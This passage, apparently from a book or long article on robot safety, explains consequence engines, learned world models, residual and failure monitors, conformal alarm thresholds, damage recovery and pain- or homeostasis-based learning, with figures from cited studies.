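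Dennis and colleagues used software that checks every possible run of a program. In a small grid world with two simulated humans, they proved that a human never fell into the hole if the robot had detected the danger and had a safe path to reach them. They couldn't prove that nobody would ever fall, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the human. One of the two humans was always safe and the other was not, only because of which corner the robot drove to first.

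The same predictions can also serve a robot that does harm. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, had a NAO help another robot, again standing in for a person, to choose the correct one of two buttons. The helper scored each action by its outcome for the person:

score = q_person

where q_person is high if the person ends up far from the wrong button. They then changed that single line. With score = q_robot, the helper went to the correct button itself and ignored the person. With score = −q_person, it pointed the person to the wrong button. The simulator worked in the same way in all three cases.

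### Does a safe robot need self-awareness?

Winfield concludes from this kind of design that safe autonomous robots may be impossible without some form of self-awareness. Designers normally try to list every hazard in advance and build in a response to each. He argues that in a place full of people and moving objects, the robot has to identify hazards as it meets them. To do that, it must predict the consequences of its own actions, which requires a model of itself.

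By his modest definition, a robot is self-aware if it has a model of itself (the "self") and responds sensibly to new situations for which nobody programmed or trained it (the "awareness"). He doesn't claim that such a robot would be sentient, and he says it would fail the mirror test, in which an animal has to recognise its own reflection.

The experiments support the claim that a robot can use a simulation of itself and its neighbours to keep its distance and to intercept a simple robot before it reaches a hole, but they don't show that safety requires such a simulation. A robot with a downward-facing sensor can stop at a hole without a model of itself, even if nobody listed the hole as a hazard. The case for simulation is stronger when the danger depends on several moving objects, as in the corridor, but Blum and colleagues compared the engine there with only one alternative, which had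 rather limited information.

The robots also never faced the kind of new situation that Winfield's definition requires. In the rescue trials, the researchers gave the robot the position of the hole, and its model of the surroundings was fixed, so it couldn't have responded if the arena had changed. In the corridor, the simulator contained an exact copy of the program that controlled the other robots. Winfield mentions a four-legged robot that recovered from damage by learning its altered shape. This comes closer to a new situation, but the robot's model covered only its body.

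It is therefore still unclear how an engine of this kind would cope with a hazard its designers hadn't foreseen. A simulator with general physics can predict a collision with an object of unfamiliar shape if the sensors detect the object, but not the effect of something that neither the sensors nor the physics represent.

### Where prediction breaks down

The delivery robot on the freshly mopped landing would have this problem if its simulator assumed a dry floor. At 0.5 m from the stairs, the engine would still classify continuing at full speed as safe, although the robot could no longer stop in time. Running more simulations wouldn't help, because they would all make the same assumption.

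Even a good simulator makes wrong predictions if it starts from wrong measurements. Blum and colleagues recorded six robots for about eight minutes and compared their paths with the simulator's predictions. The main source of error was probably the tracking system, whose coordinates were rotated by about 3 degrees. Over 1 m, that puts a robot about 5 cm from its predicted position, nearly a quarter of the 22 cm safety distance.

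The engine partly makes up for such errors by discarding its predictions every half second and starting again from new measurements. Predictions of an encounter improve as the robots approach each other, but the robots then have less room to act on them. Blum and colleagues used an unusually precise tracking system. A robot that had to locate people with its own camera would make larger errors, and image processing would compete with the simulator for computing power.

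A robot can also detect a danger too late to avoid it if its prediction horizon, meaning how far ahead it simulates, is too short. If the simulation updates every half second, an e-puck moves only 5 cm between updates, but the delivery robot would travel 0.5 m. The delivery robot needs another 0.45 m to stop on a dry floor, so it would have to look at least 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95 m ahead to be sure of stopping in time, even if the simulations themselves took no time.

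A robot can also look too far ahead. Prediction errors accumulate, and sooner or later almost every simulated future contains something dangerous. Blum and colleagues point out that a robot with an unlimited horizon would be paralysed because it would reject every action. They let the horizon vary between 7.5 and 15 seconds. The engine extended the horizon by 50% for the next simulation after a safe prediction, and cut it by 20% and reran the simulation at once after a dangerous one. The robot could therefore disregard a danger 12 seconds away until it came closer. Another solution would be to give distant dangers less weight.

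Computing time limits how many actions the robot can compare. The simulator for the e-pucks ran about 600 times faster than real time on a laptop, so in half a second it could simulate 300 seconds, or 30 actions of 10 seconds each. A grid covering the whole arena would have taken the full half second. To save time, the engine ignored distant robots and destinations, so it needed only about nine simulations per step.

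More complicated robots take much longer to simulate. Winfield cites a humanoid whose simulation ran at a quarter of real time on a workstation, so looking 10 seconds ahead would take 40 seconds for a single action. Testing sequences of actions takes even longer, because 30 options at each of three successive steps give 30³ = 27,000 sequences. Blum and colleagues avoided this by assuming that the robot would stick to one action throughout each simulation. The robot can therefore miss a safe manoeuvre that requires turning left and then right.

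People are the hardest part to model. In most of these experiments, the engine predicted that others would keep moving in the same direction at the same speed unless they met an obstacle. That assumption may hold for someone absorbed in a phone, but a person who has seen the robot will often react to it.

Winfield describes a test in which two robots approached each other, each predicting the consequences of its own actions on the assumption that the other would drive straight on. In four of five runs they passed without difficulty. In the other run they turned into each other's path at the same moment and shuffled about before getting past, as people sometimes do on a pavement. Both predictions were wrong because each robot had turned in response to its prediction about the other, instead of driving straight on.

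A robot can sometimes check what a person knows instead of guessing. In some of the NAO trials, the robot called out "danger!" If the proxy human replied that it had understood, the robot assumed the proxy knew about the hazard and let it continue. Checking this way could avoid unnecessary collisions in a rescue, but it takes time, and a person may say "yes" without having understood. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, think the model of the human may be the hardest component to build, but that a limited one could be enough for a robot with a narrow job.

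### A model that learned from simulated falls

A robot can use a neural network that has learned to predict the results of its actions, often called a world model, instead of running a hand-built simulator during operation. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes systems that use world models to rank candidate actions or reject unsafe ones. For example, in *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm retreats if the predicted result of its next movement looks too risky.

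*Learned Perceptive Forward Dynamics Model for Safe and Platform-aware Robotic Navigation* (Roth, Frey and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network trained for ANYmal, a four-legged robot that walks over rough ground. The network receives a height map of the terrain, recent measurements from the robot's body and a planned series of speed commands. It predicts where the robot will be at each future time step and how likely it is to fail, for example by falling or colliding.

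The planner starts with one series of commands and makes many random variations of it. The network predicts the result of each, and the planner gives it a reward R, which depends on how close the robot gets to its goal and on the predicted risk. It then combines the variations into a better plan, weighting each one by

w_i = exp((R_i − R_max)/γ) / Σ_j exp((R_j − R_max)/γ)

R_max is the highest reward in the group, and γ sets how strongly the planner favours the best variations. With γ = 1 and three variations with rewards of 10, 9 and 5, the weights are about 73%, 27% and 0.5%, so the worst variation has almost no influence. Averaging two good plans can produce a bad one. If one plan passes left of a rock and the other passes right, their average may lead straight into it. The planner therefore repeats the prediction over several rounds and carries out the series with the highest reward.

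Roth and colleagues taught the network about danger in a conventional simulator, where thousands of virtual robots could fall and crash without breaking anything. They then trained it further on data from the physical robot, which an expert had steered through various environments. Their predictor estimated the robot's position 41% better on average than the methods they compared it with. In simulated rough terrain, this led to a 27% higher rate of successful navigation. They also showed the planner working on the physical robot.

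This approach addresses some of the weaknesses of the consequence engine. The network is fast enough to run on the robot's own computer, and because it receives recent body measurements, it can detect rough or slippery ground that a height map doesn't show. However, the robot has to walk on that ground to get these measurements, so they may come too late if the first step is dangerous.

The training data also lacks realistic examples of falls in snow or soft vegetation. The expert kept the physical robot on safe paths, so every fall in the data comes from the simulator, which doesn't reproduce these surfaces properly. The network can still learn from the physical data how ANYmal normally moves through snow.

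## Monitoring the body and the controller

A robot's consequence engine uses predictions to choose an action. Afterward, the robot can compare the predicted result with what its sensors measured. A mismatch may mean that the body has changed, for example because a brake has worn down. But a robot with a sound body can also fail when its policy can't handle a situation. An arm that learned to fold flat towels may fumble with a crumpled one even though every joint moves as commanded. The robot therefore needs runtime monitors, which check for failure during operation, for both its body and its policy.

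### Measured minus predicted

Engineers call the gap between a measurement and the model's prediction a residual:

residual = measured value − predicted value

The delivery robot should need 25 cm to brake from 1 m/s. In the near miss at the stairwell it needed 28 cm, a residual of +3 cm. To interpret that residual, we need to know how much a healthy robot's stopping distance varies. Suppose it follows a bell curve around 25 cm with a standard deviation of 1 cm. An alarm threshold of +3 cm will then cause a false alarm about once in 740 stops, or every day and a half if the robot stops 500 times a day. Raising the threshold to +4 cm cuts this to about one every two months, but a worn brake can then use up 4 cm of the 5 cm safety margin before the alarm triggers.

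Averaging helps the robot detect slow wear. If the errors are independent, the average of nine stops scatters by a third of a centimetre, so a 1 cm threshold on the average is as strict as a 3 cm threshold on a single stop. Averaging doesn't help when a brake snaps, because the robot needs nine stops to detect the change.

A residual shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause. A long stop could come from a worn brake, a wet floor, a heavy parcel or an error in the depth camera. A second residual, for wheel speed, can help separate these causes. If the wheels slow as predicted but the robot keeps sliding, the floor is probably slippery. If the wheels take longer than predicted to slow, the cause is more likely to be the brake or the load.

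Learning can also hide a fault. If the delivery robot updates its braking figure after every stop, as it did after the near miss, the residual stays close to zero while the brake wears away. An engineer can still detect the wear by keeping the original model as a fixed reference alongside the updated one.

### Walking on a broken leg

Bongard, Zykov and Lipson used mismatches of this kind in 2006 to let a four-legged robot work out its own shape. The robot kept several candidate models of its body, tried movements for which the models gave different predictions, and favoured the models that best predicted its sensor readings. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its models to match its new shape and used the new model to find another way of walking.

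A robot may not need to diagnose damage in order to work around it. *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013) compares this to medicine, where patients need a doctor to find the cause of a pain but can usually predict which movements will hurt.

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, skip the diagnosis altogether. They argue that the sensors for it are expensive, that the diagnosis may be wrong, and that the designers may have prepared no plan for the fault in question. Their six-legged robot has a map of about 13,000 gaits instead, which differ in how much of the time each leg touches the ground. An algorithm builds the map before deployment by simulating millions of behaviours and keeping the fastest gait for each pattern of leg use. When the robot notices a drop in performance, it works through a loop:

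1. It picks a gait that the map rates as fast, or one whose rating is still very uncertain.
2. It walks with that gait and measures its speed with a depth camera.
3. It corrects the rating of that gait and of similar ones. If a gait that relies on the broken leg turns out slow, its neighbours on the map lose ground too.
4. It stops once a tested gait reaches more than 90% of the highest speed that the corrected map predicts for any gait.

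If the best remaining prediction is 0.25 m/s, for example, a gait that manages 0.23 m/s ends the search. Cully and colleagues ran 40 searches for each condition on the physical robot and compared the results with a standard hand-designed gait. These are the median speeds:

| Condition | Standard gait | Gait found by the robot |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 0.24 m/s | 0.32 m/s |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
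| One leg without power | 0.03 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| One leg missing | 0.04 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 m/s | 0.17 m/s |

Across the four kinds of damage, the median search took 66 seconds and 8 trials, and one search in twenty took longer than 134 seconds. The method also worked on an eight-joint arm with 14 different faults, usually in under 30 seconds.

Recovery begins only after the leg has broken. It restores the robot's ability to do its job but doesn't make the robot less likely to break a leg. The search is also risky, because the damaged robot could fall during any of the eight experimental gaits. And because the score counts only speed, a fast gait that puts full weight on a cracked leg will rank well until the leg snaps. A drone that has lost a rotor doesn't even have a minute to experiment.

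*Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control* (2016) makes a similar point about the first trials after damage, when the robot may still walk badly. It proposes choosing a gait in advance that copes well on average with the kinds of damage that might occur, even if another gait would suit the intact robot better. This reduces the effects of a broken leg but doesn't prevent the break either. To prevent it, the robot has to act earlier, for instance by calling a technician when a residual slowly rises or refusing a load that the leg can't carry.

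### When damage looks like progress

A robot that recovers from a fault by learning depends on its measure of success. Baldini, Braccini and Roli (2025), in *Fault Recovery Through Online Adaptation of Boolean Network Robots*, show how that measure can fail. They simulated a small two-wheeled robot with 24 proximity sensors and 24 light sensors. Its controller is a network of 500 nodes, each with a value of 0 or 1 that depends on three other nodes. The network stays fixed, and the robot adapts by changing which nodes receive the sensor signals, up to six at a time. Like Bertoni's robot, it tries a new arrangement every other period.

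The robot had two tasks, avoiding obstacles on a square circuit and driving towards a light. It had 480 periods to learn each task and another 480 after Baldini and colleagues damaged it. They either slowed one or both wheels to half speed or interfered with the connections between the sensors and the controller. A faulty connection delivered no signal, a constant value or random values, and the number of faulty connections ranged from 3 to all 24. They ran 2,500 controllers for each setting and dropped those that hadn't learned the task before the damage.

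In most settings the robot recovered much of its performance. Adapting the old controller was faster than learning from scratch on the damaged robot, and both reached a similar level. Among the sensor faults, random signals did the least harm when the robot was avoiding obstacles and the most when it was looking for the light. Baldini and colleagues couldn't explain why.

With one slowed wheel, the robot's score for avoiding obstacles went up.

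The score is nearly the same as Bertoni's, but it depends only on whether each motor is switched on, not on how fast the wheel turns. A robot with one slow wheel drives in a curve, which happens to suit a circuit with corners, and it scores as if it were driving straight at full speed. A residual on wheel speed would have revealed the fault at once, because a wheel that should move the robot at 2 cm/s was moving it at only 1 cm/s. A robot should therefore monitor its body separately from its success at the task.

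The robot also has to keep re-rating its best arrangement. Suppose that arrangement scored 900 before the damage and scores 300 afterwards. If the software averages the old rating with each new score, the rating falls to 600 and then to 450, so a new arrangement that scores 500 can replace it. If the software kept the rating of 900, it would reject the new arrangement and keep searching for a score that the damaged body may be unable to reach.

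Two features of the experiment make recovery look easier than it would be on a physical robot. First, the results leave out the risky exploratory periods, which make up half of the robot's working time. In the obstacle task, one such period lasts 150 seconds, longer than most of the six-legged robot's complete searches. Second, the simulated faults affected only the signals travelling to and from the controller, so they left the robot's self-evaluation intact. A broken proximity sensor would have corrupted the score as well, a problem Baldini and colleagues leave for later work.

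### Signs that a policy is out of its depth

Some recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *SAFE* (2025), which describes a failure detector for these models, reports that they succeed in 80 to 90% of attempts at tasks they were trained on, but only in 30 to 60% at new ones. Residuals on the joints will not reveal this kind of failure, so the monitor has to check the policy's inputs, its outputs or the computation between them.

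Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, look for unfamiliar observations together with uncertainty about which action to take. They measure unfamiliarity with two neural networks. The first has random settings that never change and turns each observation into a list of numbers. The second is trained to reproduce those numbers for observations from successful runs. Its output is close to the first network's on familiar observations but further away on new ones, because it wasn't trained on them. The distance between the two outputs is the unfamiliarity score.

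For the other sign, the monitor has the policy generate a batch of possible movements from the same observation. It sorts them into bins and calculates their entropy:

entropy = −Σ p · log₂ p

Here p is the share of the movements in each bin. Suppose the policy proposes eight ways past a vase, four in one bin to the left and four in another to the right. The entropy is only 1 bit because each proposal belongs to a clear plan. If the eight proposals all land in different bins, the entropy is 3 bits and the policy has no clear plan. A simple measure of spread could miss this difference, since the left and right movements are far apart even when both are fine.

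The monitor adds up each score over a short window so that one odd image doesn't set it off. Römer and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object) and two physical ones (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair). They provoked failures by changing things like the size of the blocks or the starting position of the rope. The table gives averages over the five tasks. A false alarm is an alarm during a run that succeeded. The last column gives the average time at which correct alarms occurred, as a share of the longest permitted run.

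| What triggers the alarm | Failures detected | False alarms | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs, sensitive threshold | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both signs, stricter threshold | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either sign, sensitive threshold | 100% | 95% | 2% |

The monitor in the last row interrupts almost every run as soon as it starts. The other two rows are more useful, but their results are probably slightly too favorable, because Römer and colleagues chose the window length and their preferred threshold based on performance on these same tasks. Each physical task also had only 20 test runs.

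Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, also train their detectors only on successful runs, since nobody can collect examples of every possible failure. They compared several scores for detecting failures on four simulated tasks and two physical ones, in which a pair of robot arms folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. The average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the physical robots. These figures use the best score in each setting, and no single detector achieved them everywhere. The most reliable score, which measures how unusual an observation is, took at most 0.04 seconds per step. A rival method that generates 256 possible movements took 1.45 seconds, which was too slow for the physical arms.

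*SAFE* trains its detector on failed runs as well as successful ones. The detector is a small network that takes the numbers from the last layer of the vision-language-action model, just before the model converts them into movements, and turns them into a failure score. The developers trained it on several tasks at once so that it might also work on new ones. Their physical tests covered 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each.

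The developers report how often a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one. Guessing would give 50%. The better of their two versions reached 78% on unfamiliar simulated tasks. With the physical arm, it reached 87% on familiar tasks but only 64% on unfamiliar ones, which is not very reliable. They suggest that failures in the physical tasks were too varied to produce a common pattern in the model.

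It is harder to establish how much warning these monitors give. An alarm 30% of the way through a 60-second run comes at 18 seconds, which is ample warning if the robot drops a glass at 40 seconds but too late if it drops it at 17. Römer and colleagues' averages don't distinguish these cases. Many of the alarms that Xu and colleagues illustrate come at the moment of failure, for example as an object slips out of the gripper. For *SAFE*, people marked on video when each failed run went wrong, and some alarms came before the marked time. For one model in simulation, the detector flagged 40% of the failures after the first time step. The robot had hardly moved by then, so the detector may have recognised a difficult starting position rather than a mistake.

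A failure detector can look accurate just by tracking elapsed time. In some simulated tasks, successful runs end early while failed runs continue until time runs out, so a detector that only counted seconds would separate them perfectly. *SAFE* corrects for this by comparing scores at the same point in every run of a task. Römer and colleagues found that scores that accumulate over a whole run benefit from the same effect and raise the alarm late.

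### Setting the threshold from successful runs

All three works use conformal prediction, a statistical method that derives an alarm threshold from past scores. Suppose a developer records 19 successful runs, notes the highest score in each, and sets the threshold at the highest of these 19 numbers. If a new successful run follows under the same conditions, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score. The new run therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the threshold, which limits false alarms to 5% of successful runs. This works for any score, even if the scores don't follow a bell curve.

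With M successful runs and a tolerated false-alarm rate δ, the developer puts the M highest scores in ascending order and takes number

k = ⌈(M + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 50 runs and a target of 10%, 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, so the threshold is the 46th score. For ten runs and a target of 5%, 11 × 0.95 = 10.45, which calls for an eleventh score that doesn't exist. Under this rule, ten runs can't support any target below about 9%. Römer and colleagues had ten for each physical task and averaged their results over targets from 1 to 10%, so most of those targets were stricter than the data could guarantee.

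Scores often change during a normal run, so a constant threshold can be too lax at one moment and too strict at another. Xu and colleagues instead use a threshold that varies during the run. They calculate the normal course of the score from some of the successful runs, then use the rest to find how far above that course the threshold must be for the score to stay below it throughout a run.

A guarantee that covers whole runs matters because the chance of a false alarm grows over a run. If a threshold allows a 5% chance of a false alarm at each moment, and a run has 20 independent moments, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The true figure would be lower because successive moments in a real run resemble each other. Römer and colleagues' sensitive threshold has no guarantee because it treats each moment separately.

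The method assumes that the new run uses the same policy under the same conditions as the recorded runs, and that nobody recorded only the tidiest ones. Robots easily break this assumption. *SAFE* sets its threshold on familiar tasks and applies it to unfamiliar ones, and false alarms exceeded the target on three of five benchmarks. When Xu and colleagues gave their physical arms a crumpled towel or one of a new colour, the original threshold sometimes flagged most of the runs, including successful ones. They could set a new threshold for each situation, but they would first need successful runs in that situation. They also note that many of the flagged successes were slow or jerky, so some of these alarms may have been partly justified.

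Online adaptation breaks the assumption too. Each time the robot changes its policy, someone has to record new runs before the guarantee applies again.

Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee covers only false alarms. A monitor that never raises an alarm would meet any target.

### Why most alarms can be wrong

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 runs and 2% of them fail. Its monitor detects 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successful runs.

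- 20 runs fail, and the monitor catches 18 of them.
- 980 runs succeed, and the monitor interrupts 49 of them.

That makes 67 alarms, of which 18, or about 27%, are correct. The monitor is good by the standards of the experiments above, but most of its alarms are false because successes far outnumber failures.

If a robot attempting unfamiliar tasks fails in 40% of its runs, the same monitor gives 360 correct alarms and 30 false ones, so 92% of the alarms are right. Most of the experiments resemble this second case, because researchers need plenty of failures to test a detector. With Römer and colleagues' sensitive threshold and a failure rate of 2%, only about 5% of alarms would be right. This estimate is pessimistic, since they measured false alarms largely under altered conditions, but it shows that the detection rate alone is a poor guide to how many alarms will be right when a robot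 rarely fails.

Whether 27% is good enough depends on how much disruption an alarm causes. The robot makes 49 unnecessary stops to catch 18 failures, or 2.7 for each failure. If each stop takes a minute of somebody's time and the useful stops always prevent the failure, the alarms save time overall if a failure would take more than about four minutes to deal with. A broken arm or an injured person is far worse than losing four minutes. But people who respond to 49 false alarms may start ignoring all of them, including the 18 useful ones.

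A second monitor could help separate the correct alarms from the false ones, though it is hard to make its mistakes independent of the first monitor's. If they were independent and both monitors had the same error rates, the second would confirm about 16 of the 18 correct alarms and only 2 or 3 of the 49 false ones, so 87% of the confirmed alarms would be right.

### Confident mistakes and shared faults

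Römer and colleagues' monitor raises an alarm only when the image looks unfamiliar and the policy's proposed movements disagree. An arm that has learned to lift cups by the handle might meet a cup with a hairline crack in its handle. The image looks familiar and all eight proposed movements go for the handle, so the monitor raises no alarm before the handle comes off. It would also raise no alarm if the cup looked strange but the proposed movements agreed. Römer and colleagues suggest letting either sign trigger the alarm when a failure could hurt people or damage expensive things, and accepting the extra interruptions.

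A detector trained on failed runs doesn't depend on the policy being undecided, so it can catch some confident mistakes. In simulated examples from *SAFE*, the robot missed the object, closed its gripper on nothing and still moved to where it should have put the object down. The detector, which had been trained on other failed runs, raised the alarm during that movement.

The detector still depends on the policy's internal representation of the scene, so when that representation is wrong, the policy makes a mistake and the detector misses it. If the vision-language-action model represents a glass door and an open doorway with the same numbers, a detector that reads those numbers can't tell them apart either. Römer and colleagues' familiarity check has the same weakness because it uses the policy's image-processing network. Sharing parts of the policy does make a monitor sensitive to what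 matters for the policy. It also adds very little computation, with the *SAFE* detector taking less than a millisecond per step.

A simple sensor outside the policy can cover some of these cases. A force sensor in the gripper registers an empty grasp whatever the camera shows, and a bumper switch detects a glass door. These sensors are cruder than a neural network and react later, but a smeared lens doesn't affect them.

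### After the alarm

*SAFE* names three responses to an alarm: stopping, backtracking and asking for help. The robot can also hand over to a separate recovery policy or a fixed backup controller. The right choice depends on what the robot is doing, and a walking robot, for example, can't freeze mid-stride. An arm holding a pan of hot oil should stop moving but keep its grip, so cutting the power would be a mistake.

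The body's residuals can help the robot choose how to respond to an alarm. If the joints are following their commands and only the policy monitor has raised an alarm, a sensible first move is to back out along the path the arm just took, as long as nobody has stepped into it. If a joint is not responding as predicted, the robot had better stay still and call someone, for the same reason that Kuehn and Haddadin's arm goes passive in severe pain. A robot that monitors only its policy can't distinguish these cases, because a sagging arm also produces unfamiliar images.

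None of the three detector studies shows that acting on the alarms prevents harm. The researchers let the robots continue after an alarm so they could check the alarms against how the runs ended. If a robot at work stops at every alarm, nobody sees how the runs would have ended. Its log would contain 67 interrupted runs, with no way to tell the 18 prevented failures from the 49 needless stops. Before the robot can learn from its alarms, someone has to inspect the scene after each stop or let the robot continue when a failure would do no damage.

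## Learning which situations lead to harm

A reflex can work perfectly without teaching the robot anything. The delivery robot could bump into the same glass door every morning and back off correctly each time. To learn from the bump, it has to connect the harm with something it could have noticed beforehand, and then act differently because of that connection.

### Linking a cue to an injury

*A brain-inspired robot pain model based on a spiking neural network* (Feng and Zeng, 2022) describes a connection of this kind, built for a NAO humanoid. The network uses the arm's previous position and the last movement command to predict where the camera should see the robot's left hand. If the hand is somewhere else, a group of "pain" neurons fires, so the pain signal is a residual like those in the previous section. Another group of neurons fires when the camera detects an object that could serve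 as a warning cue.

The network learns by a rule called spike-timing-dependent plasticity. The connection from a cue neuron to a pain neuron gets stronger if the cue neuron fires shortly before the pain neuron, and weaker if it fires shortly after. The change shrinks quickly as the gap between the two spikes grows. With Feng and Zeng's settings, a cue neuron that fires 5 milliseconds before the pain neuron adds about 0.30 to the strength of the connection, and one that fires 5 milliseconds after it subtracts about 0.06. Once the connection is strong enough, the cue alone makes the pain neurons fire.

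Feng and Zeng tested the network on a physical robot, but they staged the injuries to avoid breaking it. In the first task, the robot had to report an injury. They treated the arm as one rigid piece, so it counted as broken when a black object bent it at the elbow. In another version of this task, the black object struck the arm and the software stopped carrying out movement commands, as if the motors had failed. Both times the hand wasn't where the network predicted, and the robot called out "OUCH!". In the second task, the black object approached again, and the robot moved to avoid it before any injury occurred.

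This is one of the few demonstrations of a real robot learning a danger cue, but Feng and Zeng give no success rates. They also programmed the avoidance movement themselves, so the robot learned only when to react. The tests used only one conspicuous object, so they don't show whether the network would learn the right cue in a busy room, where it might instead learn to react to the person holding the object.

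Timing is a bigger problem. The robot reads its sensors every 100 milliseconds, and at that gap the rule changes the connection by only about 0.00002, so the cue has to be in view when the injury happens. If the delivery robot passes a wet-floor sign and slips ten seconds later, this rule won't connect the two.

The rule may also make false alarms permanent. If it stays active after training, then each time the black object appears without causing harm, the cue neurons still fire just before the pain neurons, which strengthens the connection as if the robot had been hurt again.

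### Pain as information and pain as a penalty

Feng and Zeng's robot had a ready-made way of avoiding danger. A robot without one can learn to avoid danger through reinforcement learning, and the obvious approach is to reduce its reward whenever it receives a pain signal. In *Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals*, Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter (2017) compared this with giving the pain signal to the policy as an extra sensor input.

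They simulated a NAO arm with two joints, which had to bring its hand within 1 cm of a target. A joint produced a pain signal when it entered the outermost 10% of its range at either end, and the signal grew as the joint approached its mechanical stop. One version of the arm learned only from a reward of 10 for reaching the target. The others also received the pain signal as a penalty of up to 0.1, as an input, or as both. The table compares these versions with the arm that learned from reward alone, and asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

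| | Pain as penalty | Pain as input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position error after training | −7% | −31% | −9% |
| Position error summed over training | +44%* | −1% | +19%* |
| Pain signal during training | +50%* | −3% | +27%* |
| Pain signal after training | +23% | −22% | +18% |

Penalising pain made the arm learn more slowly and spend more of its training near its mechanical stops, both of which a designer would want to avoid. Using pain as an input reduced error by 31%, but this benefit is less certain because, with p = 0.15, chance alone would produce a difference this large fairly often.

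Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues suspect that adding reward and punishment together loses information. A reward of 100 with a punishment of 90 gives 10, the same as a reward of 10 with no punishment, so the learner can't distinguish a painful success from a small painless one. Another possible reason is their learning algorithm, which adjusts the policy only after an action turns out better than expected, so pain never pushes the policy directly away from the movement that caused it. Other algorithms also adjust the policy after bad outcomes, and penalties might work better with them.

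More information about contact isn't always better either. Kohlbrenner, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026), in *Move, don't think*, trained over 200 humanoids with reinforcement learning to play simplified dodgeball. The humanoids learned to dodge from fewer examples when their proximity sensors were coarse and lossy than when they had high-resolution coverage. Having them anticipate when and where the ball would hit made learning less efficient. The pain input in the NAO simulation was also very simple, with one number per joint that gave the direction the arm should move to relieve the pain.

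### Reward as a return to balance

A robot usually has several internal conditions to maintain, such as battery charge and motor temperature. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) offers a way to combine them. The theory is about animals and was tested in simulations and against animal experiments, but its mathematics applies to any learner that can measure its internal conditions.

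Each condition i has a current value hᵢ and a set point hᵢ*, the value it should ideally have. The distance from all the set points together is called the drive:

D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

With n and m both equal to 2, D is ordinary straight-line distance. If a robot's battery is 40 units below its set point and its motor temperature is 30 units above its own, the drive is √(40² + 30²) = 50. If the robot recharges fully while the motor stays hot, the drive falls to 30 and the reward is 20. If it cools the motor to its set point and leaves the battery alone, the drive falls only to 40 and the reward is 10. If it keeps moving until the deviations are 42 and 36, the drive rises to about 55 and the reward is about −5.

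The designer has to decide how many degrees of heat are as bad as one percentage point of charge, because the formula adds the two together. The exponents n and m can give large deviations more weight. With n = 4 and m = 2, cooling a motor from 30 units above its set point to 20 earns 500 points if every other variable is at its set point, while cooling it from 10 to 0 earns 100.

The learner also has to discount later rewards, which means giving them less weight. Suppose the robot can lower its drive from 50 to 30 directly, or first let it climb to 90 and then bring it down to 30. Without discounting, both routes earn a total reward of 20, since the detour earns −40 + 60. The robot would then incur no penalty for overheating a motor almost to destruction, provided the motor cooled down later. If each step counts for 90% of the one before, the detour earns −40 + 0.9 × 60 = 14, while the direct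 route still earns 20. Keramati and Gutkin prove in general that, with discounting, the behaviour that collects the most reward also minimises the discounted sum of deviations.

A learner with this kind of reward can also act before anything goes wrong. In an animal experiment that Keramati and Gutkin cite, a signal always preceded an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the signal came without alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. A simulated learner using the drive formula learned to do the same. A robot could similarly learn to start its cooling fan at the bottom of a long ramp.

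In another of their simulations, a learner had to avoid a fatal state without ever visiting it. The learner started 30 units from its set point with no prior knowledge and could move one unit in either direction at each step. In a million steps, it never went further than 40 units from the set point. Among 100,000 such learners, each followed for 1,500 steps, the greatest distance was 61 units. Long runs of steps in the wrong direction are unlikely when a learner moves at random, and every outward step brought a small penalty, which gave the learner an incentive to turn back well before the extremes.

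Heat, wear and battery charge worsen gradually, which gives a robot warning. The delivery robot gets no such warning near a stairwell, because all its internal conditions are still fine 1 cm from the edge. Some internal conditions can also become so poor that the robot cannot recover. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) uses "vulnerability" for cases in which a poor internal state makes it harder to improve that state, as when a robot's battery is too low for it to reach its charger.

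*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes a penalty for leaving the preferred ranges of variables such as energy, thermal load and motor strain, with a weight that sets its importance relative to the robot's task. If the weight is low, the reward for enough deliveries will outweigh the penalty for burning out a motor, just as ten parcels made up for knocking somebody over in the earlier example.

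### Forgetting a disaster

Even with a huge penalty for a sudden accident like falling down the stairs, a robot may not learn to avoid it permanently after one or two falls. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) show in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* that a learner may work out how to avoid a disaster, avoid it for a long time, then forget about it and do it again.

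A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that estimates the Q-value of each action, which is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes that action now and acts well afterwards. The learner normally picks the action with the highest Q-value. It stores its experiences in a memory called a replay buffer, and the network trains on random samples from it.

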